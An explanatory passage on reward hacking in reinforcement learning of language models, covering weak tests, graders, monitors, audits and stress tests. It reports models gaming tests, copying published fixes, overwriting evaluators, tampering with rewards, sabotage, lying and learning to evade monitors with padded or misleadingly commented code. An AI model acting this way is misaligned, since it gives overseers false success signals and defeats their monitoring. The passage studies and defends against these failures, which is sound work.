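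The first version of the paper reported 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks had accepted only the official fix. Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the official fix in 28 of 91 passing "exploits" without having it in its prompt. When a fix is short, a model trying to cheat may find that solving the issue is the easiest way to pass. It may also remember the fix.

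A weak test could inflate the published scores of every model. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap exists because the exploited tasks are easier to pass by any means. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and compared the exploited tasks with others that the attacker could pass, a modest gap remained (p = 0.014).

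Ordinary solutions are wrong much less often than an attacker's. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded solutions that had passed their tests, and Rajan compared 873 of these with the official fixes. On a case described in the issue, 19.4 percent gave a different result from the official fix, but many of the differences were harmless, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, both models judged 6.4 percent wrong, and at least one judged 10.5 percent wrong. Some of the wrong fixes were incomplete, and others handled only the exact cases in the tests. In a newer collection from Nvidia, the rate of wrong fixes was 2.3 percent. No person checked any of these judgments.

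Estimates of this kind can differ widely. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong, or 0.9 percent. An audit called TestJack, which writes new tests for requirements that a patch may have missed, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts. Rajan confirmed a patch as wrong only if it produced a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so his figure is a lower bound. The estimates are too far apart to establish how many passing patches are wrong.

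Adding tests is the obvious remedy, but every new test is another chance to reject correct work. If each of $n$ tests wrongly rejects a correct program with probability $e$, independently of the others, the false negative rate of the whole suite is

$$\text{FNR} = 1-(1-e)^n$$

If each test has a 0.1 percent chance ($e$) of rejecting a correct program, a suite of three tests rejects 0.3 percent of correct programs, and a suite of 105 rejects about 10 percent. Automatically written tests can have a much higher error rate. When Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block known bad patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. Running each new test on the official fix first will catch these, but not a test that accepts the official fix and rejects a different correct one.

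Careful repair by people doesn't fully solve the problem either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of a 731-task benchmark, in which an automated audit flagged 387 tasks for revision. According to Rajan, the maintainers spent 404 hours and repaired or retired 480 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then tried to get bad patches past the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, once seeing the tests and once not, and succeeded on 23 of them.

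Some strict graders hold up well. In Terminal-Bench-Science, where code checks outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, an attacking agent with an hour per task passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as by rescaling them or deleting values. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing clearly wrong. The other five had loose tolerances or ignored part of the output, faults that none of Rajan's attacks had revealed.

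### Correct results by a bad route

A grader that made no errors about the result would still give full credit to a lucky guess or a copied answer. In the access-rule experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a check of the decision alone soon stopped teaching the policy anything, because nearly every decision was already right even though the reasons were not. The researchers cite earlier tests in which only about half of the features that models gave as reasons for such decisions actually mattered. Frontier models did little better in those tests than a model with 14 billion parameters. A grader that checks only the decision could give all of those models equally good scores.

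In a larger example, the overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The copied code was correct, so the tests correctly accepted it. When the maintainers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of the 351 tasks. For about a third of these tasks, the score had therefore measured the model's ability to find a solution rather than write one. For the rest, the model could apparently write a solution but had copied one anyway.

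The maintainers turned off network access while an agent works and removed the old project history, from which an agent could recover the fix. They also made the grader undo any changes to the tests before running them. Previously, the prompt had only told agents not to edit the tests. These measures limit how an agent can get a passing result. Stricter tests could not have done this, because a copied fix passes any test that the official fix passes.

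With the same flaw in training, GRPO would reinforce searching for a published solution as strongly as it reinforces real debugging. The policy would then be poorly prepared for problems that have no published solution.

### What cheating teaches a model

Anthropic has studied whether a model that learns to cheat its grader also changes in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, learning to cheat could lead to deception and sabotage that nobody had trained into the model.

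MacDiarmid and colleagues tracked six measures of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. All six began to rise at about the time successful hacks passed 2 percent of training episodes. In a comparison run in the same environments, a penalty discouraged hacking, and misalignment did not rise. This suggests that hacking, rather than programming practice in general, caused the rise.

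The Decoder reports that strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules, not just to pass tests.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It would take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. But it stayed aligned except in pursuit of reward on the current task. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

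This change is narrower than the one in the 2025 study, which did report sabotage. The two studies used different models and training environments, so it's hard to say why their results differ. The narrower result is only partly comforting, because much of the work people give agents has a visible measure of success, such as a set of tests to pass.

Neither experiment implies that every gap in a test suite makes a model dangerous. The wrong programs in Zhang's runs looked like honest attempts with bugs, and Zhang points out that they lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider change. The risk is probably greater when a policy has to do something recognizably improper to pass, such as tampering with the tests, than when the tests just miss a mistake.

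### Hacking rates in released models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has compared how often released models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. It published the results on 1 December 2026, according to *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

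| Model | Developer | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but the exact rates depend on how tempting the 25 scenarios are, so they are probably better evidence of how the models rank than of how often each one cheats in everyday use. A low rate also doesn't show that a developer's training graders were sound, since the developer may have trained the model separately not to exploit them. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, whose open-weight models were among the worst for hacking.

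## Catching the failure while training runs

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade their policy's answers at every checkpoint, without using those grades in training, which is how they learned that the policy was answering with braces. Researchers found most of the failures in earlier sections the same way, by using one grader to supply the reward and another only to measure the policy.

### A monitor that gives no reward

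The second grader, or monitor, can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. Suppose a judge with an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.02 supplies the reward, and the monitor is a strict program that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers but rejects 40 percent of correct ones. When true accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the judge's average rises from 0.33 to 0.52 and the program's from 0.19 to 0.31. The program's score is far too low, but it moves in the same direction as true accuracy, as does the score of any monitor with a positive $J$ and steady error rates.

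The gap between the two scores has also widened, from 0.14 to 0.21, although nothing has gone wrong. The program just misses part of the improvement. A fixed limit on the gap would therefore raise false alarms in a healthy run, and it's better to compare the changes in the two scores. If $M$ is the monitor's average and $R$ the training reward, then with steady error rates

$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta R} = \frac{J_M}{J_R} = \frac{0.59}{0.93} \approx 0.63$$

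A plot of $M$ against $R$ is then a straight line with this slope. When the policy learns to trigger the judge's errors, the reward keeps rising but the monitor's score doesn't, so the line flattens. If accuracy falls, the line turns down.

This stops working if the monitor's error rates change, most often because the policy drifts toward a notation that the program can't read. Changing the monitor's settings can also change its error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A developer who changes the configuration halfway through a run could therefore move the curve by more than the training does. It is safer to keep the monitor fixed, or to regrade the old checkpoints after any change.

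A loophole that both graders share stays hidden. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges make such similar errors that they amount to about two independent votes, so adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Similarly, if the judge and the strict program both receive the answer from the same extraction routine, neither will reveal a bug in that routine.

A monitor is also informative only if its score can rise when the model improves. One run in *VeriGate* (2026) took its reward from a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. That reward rose quickly while the score from checking final answers stayed nearly flat, and *VeriGate* interprets this as reward hacking. That may be right, and the printed example supports it, but the test used only hard problems, on which the answer score stayed close to zero for every method, including ordinary GRPO.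 On such problems, a flat answer score could mean either that the model is exploiting the grader or that the task is too difficult.

### Checks before the first step

Some of a grader's errors are easy to find without training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote graders for arithmetic, tool calls and short Python functions, included realistic mistakes in each, and paired each one with a stricter version. Both versions graded the same awkward answers. An answer that the loose grader accepts and the strict one rejects points to a specific bug.

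The loose graders accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them, so these rates are weak evidence about graders in general. The effect of each successive repair is more useful. In arithmetic, the loosest grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and stricter number parsing removed the rest. For code, refusing to count printed text as a result cut the errors from 55 to 26 in 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

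Ray also tried two existing tools, the open-source checker math-verify and a checker built on the algebra library SymPy, on 40 correct and 60 wrong answers. Both accepted all the correct answers. The SymPy checker accepted no wrong ones, while math-verify accepted 10, all of which mentioned the right number in passing without marking it as the final answer. The SymPy checker's extra strictness therefore had no downside on these cases, although Ray presents its lower total, 40 acceptances instead of 50, as a trade-off.

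A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. Developers should therefore count parsing failures separately from rejections.

Fuzzing finds only the flaws that its test inputs trigger. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, and testing it with small sums would never expose that. Ray used answers from templates and didn't train a language model on these graders, so we don't know how many of the exploits a real policy would find.

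The 13 categories of worthless answer that Huang and colleagues used can also be used to test a judge. The test should use the exact prompt and settings of the planned run and record the result for each string, because a category average can hide a single brace that passes most of the time. Sampling the starting policy as well shows how often it produces each pattern. Having the judge rank pairs of good and bad answers gives its selection error, the rate at which it prefers the bad answer, which is the better check for padding. Arunkumar and colleagues add a short pilot run that measures how often the reward saturates. The pilot would have ruled out their outcome-only check within a few steps.

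None of these tests can find an error in the standard itself. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one important rule from an access policy, the grader made the wrong decision in 10 percent of the 124,416 possible cases. Only someone with the complete rule list could have noticed the errors.

Audits before training also go out of date as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers accepted 32 percent of a weak model's wrong answers, while the same judge accepted 83 percent of a strong model's.

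### What to log, and what the patterns suggest

The first things to log are the training reward and the monitor's score on the same answers. A slow monitor can grade a random fraction of each batch. Splitting both scores by problem difficulty helps, since the exploits that Lyu and colleagues recorded appeared only on hard problems, and an overall average would dilute them.

The next metrics to watch are the spread of scores within each group and the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score. It helps to count all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

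Length, format and the number of tool calls take almost no effort to record, but tracking length alone would not have revealed the padding in the sufficiency runs by Arunkumar and colleagues. Counting cited features revealed it within the first third of training. So it's worth counting whatever the grader might overrate, such as cited features, headings, searches or assurances that a task is complete.

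The table lists the usual patterns. They are starting points for reading answers, and several can occur together.

| Training reward | Monitor | Other signs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Wrong answers among those accepted | Exploited grader |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Growing counts of items, headings or searches | Padding |
| Near its maximum | Flat | Nearly every group passes in full | Saturation |
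| Steady or rising | Falls | More unparsed answers; many rejected answers are correct | Format drift |
| Near zero | Near zero | Nearly every group fails in full | Problems too hard |
| Rises | Rises | People or an outside benchmark see no gain | Shared loophole |

The last pattern is why a third measurement is useful, even an infrequent one. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench in this way. The model may also be learning nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues trained with an off-the-shelf GRPO library and got checkpoints that training had silently left unchanged.

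Reward hacking can return after the gap closes. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, but it later tried again and succeeded. One policy ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of its answers and solving 1.2 percent of the problems.

A growing gap between the rewards from an exploitable grader and a secure one doesn't always mean that a model is cheating. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own exploitable grader. A secure grader checks the same programs, and the training software logs the difference between the two rewards. EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and expected the difference to grow as the models learned to cheat. It grew about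 five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts whose bugs the weak tests had missed. The models hacked substantially only when EleutherAI told them to look for loopholes.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 loopholes and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3 less than 5 percent. When a monitor finds little cheating, the reason may be the choice of model more than the quality of the grader, so developers should repeat the checks when they change the base model.

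### How many accepted answers to read

When the two graders disagree, someone has to read the answers, and a random sample of accepted answers also supports a numerical guarantee. Suppose a share $f$ of accepted answers are wrong. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen accepted answers include none of them is

$$(1-f)^n$$

With $n = 300$ and $f = 0.01$, this is about 4.9 percent. So if a careful reader finds no false acceptances among 300 accepted answers, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly $3/n$. One false acceptance among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to about 2.1 percent.

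A small sample is enough to notice a large problem. If 5 percent of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. A sensible plan might be to read 60 accepted answers at each checkpoint and 300 before any important decision.

The limit applies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which differs from the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose a policy is right 95 percent of the time and the grader accepts all its correct answers. If 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong, the grader is accepting about 19 percent of wrong answers. The 1 percent figure is low only because the policy gives few wrong answers, so the same grader could do a lot of damage on harder problems, where most answers are wrong.

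Several things weaken the guarantee:

- A reader who misses half of the false acceptances doubles the limit, to 2 percent.
- Twenty checkpoints give twenty chances of an unlucky sample. Keeping 95 percent confidence across all of them raises the limit for 300 answers to about 2 percent.
- Answers to the same prompt tend to share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures within groups of eight. If false acceptances are equally correlated, 300 answers in full groups are worth only about 64 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 5 percent. Taking one answer per prompt avoids this.

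The result also applies only to the version of the policy that wrote the answers. New exploits can appear within a few dozen steps, so finding none in a sample from step 400 is weak evidence that there are none at step 500.

Random samples are good for estimating a rate but slow at finding rare exploits. To find those faster, the developer should also read answers that the judge accepts and the strict program rejects, answers with unusual length or layout, and sole accepted answers to hard problems, which GRPO reinforces most strongly. Answers chosen this way must be left out of the rate calculation above because they aren't a random sample. Some rejected answers are worth reading too. In an audit of 226,000 of them that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 percent were correct.

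### Automatic stress tests

Reading takes time, so Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tried to automate part of it. Their method, EST, builds on the same idea as Su's reformatting test. It makes five versions of an answer with a different layout and the same content, and five with the same layout and altered content. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average losses in the judge's score from the two kinds of change, EST computes

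$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}}$$

and raises an alarm when $G$ is high, meaning that the score depended mostly on layout. In their example of a good summary, the losses are 0.08 and 0.15, which makes $G$ about 0.35. In their example of an exploit, they are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.6. Akter and colleagues say that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, so the definition seems to leave out a step, such as a cap.

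Other software checks that the rewritten answers still mean the same thing, a check Su's test lacked. People agreed that the meaning was unchanged in only 87 percent of a sample, and an automatic similarity score could easily miss one corrected number.

The main result is a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent across 15 environments, so about one alarm in five was false and about one case in five was missed. But these environments were Atari games, simulated robots and similar tasks from older reinforcement learning. For language models graded by judges, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent on 1,200 examples labelled by people. Those figures may be a little generous, because they match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, while the average across all eight is 72.0 percent precision and 75.6 percent recall.

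EST also combines the layout test with other signals, chiefly the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline. Removing the layout test lowered the combined F1 score only from 0.734 to 0.694, so much of the detector's success comes from the other signals. Tracking the correlation seems to require new human ratings during the run, although Akter and colleagues say only the initial calibration needs them.

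Rephrasing a policy's answers can help reveal reward hacking even without a detector. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy, trained against a process reward model, that lost 43 percent of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased. The reasoning supposedly stayed the same, so much of the gain must have come from the wording.

### Using audits to correct the policy

In a September 2026 paper, Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't reveal accepted errors, and asked whether it could still help reduce them. They call a correction selective if it makes accepted errors less common without making correct answers less common.

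They prove that no method can guarantee this from the grader's verdicts alone. Suppose a grader accepts two groups of answers, A and B, but only one group is correct. The verdicts are the same whichever group that is. An update that makes B rarer and leaves A alone helps if B is wrong, but if A is wrong, it suppresses the correct answers. Collecting more verdicts from the same grader doesn't help, and neither does penalizing drift, because both treat the two cases alike.

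An audit, which reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct, supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate $\hat h$, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make accepted errors more common. If they audit each accepted answer with probability $\rho$, they multiply every error they find by $1/\rho$ to make up for those they didn't check. They then remove from $\hat h$ the part that points along $\hat g$, the direction that raises acceptance overall:

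$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g^{\top} \hat h}{\lVert \hat g \rVert^2}\,\hat g$$

Each training step then follows the usual GRPO update and also moves against $v$. With the shared part removed, acceptance can keep growing while the accepted answers shift from wrong to correct.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. Fine-tuning had already taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint. The table shows averages over five runs on test prompts.

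| Training | Audits per run | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| With every accepted answer audited | 293 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| With a quarter of them audited | 72 | 99.5 | 95.2 |

The audits accounted for most of the method's gain, and the projection on which its theory is based made little difference to the final result. Subtracting $\hat h$ directly, without the projection, gave 98.4 percent correct with full audits and 96.1 percent with a quarter of them. The projected version did learn faster, reaching 85.0 percent correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6 percent for direct subtraction.

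The 72 audits were for a run of only 320 answers, whereas R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million. If a grader accepted half of those, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would take more than 650,000 audits. Large runs might manage with a much smaller fraction, but when audits are rare, each one gets a large weight and the corrections are noisy. The experiment also had error-free audits and a single, obvious exploit. With fallible auditors, the policy would also be training against the auditors' mistakes.

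### When the monitor joins the reward

The same problem arises with any monitor whose verdicts affect training. One set of experiments tested it with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where the model could pass by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers. During training, it discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it was cheating on about 79 percent of new problems. EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models from the same family to learn to cheat, perhaps because its loopholes varied from problem to problem, while in these experiments the same trick worked on every problem.

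The experimenters then added monitors to detect cheating. In some runs they lowered the reward of flagged answers, and in others they removed those answers from the training data, which they called screening. Both methods worked with a perfect monitor, though cheating still rose to 0.9 percent under screening. With imperfect monitors, penalties were safer. Cheating rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening only withholds the reward for cheating, without penalizing it, so related habits can still spread. When screening removes most of a batch, the few exploits that the monitor misses also have more influence on training.

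A penalty also has to be large enough. In the penalty run that failed, an honest wrong answer earned 0.5 points for its format, a caught exploit earned the same, and an undetected exploit earned 3.5. The monitor caught 90 percent of exploits, so cheating earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

This is more than an honest failure earned, so training favoured cheating on problems the policy couldn't solve. The advantage would have disappeared only if a caught exploit earned less than about 0.17 points. But a larger penalty does more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer. Less accurate monitors left the models worse at programming, and at equal accuracy, penalties lowered programming scores by about 2.3 points more than screening did.

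Accuracy didn't fully predict which monitors would stop the cheating. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about 80 percent of the time and prevented cheating in every penalty run. A simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, with random errors, failed to prevent it in one run. A language-model judge was right about half the time during training, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of the exploits and gave some protection when used as a penalty. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three runs.

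Some policies also seem to have learned to get past the monitor. In the runs where cheating broke out, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one of these runs, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right. In another, the code had more comments, some of them misleading. The experimenters consider this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. They could see it only because they still measured every run with the original tests, which were separate from the reward and which the policy couldn't overwrite.

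A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, is especially useful because that reasoning may include a plan to cheat. If the monitor affects the reward, training can remove the plan from the chain of thought without stopping the cheating. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps chains of thought away from its automated graders.
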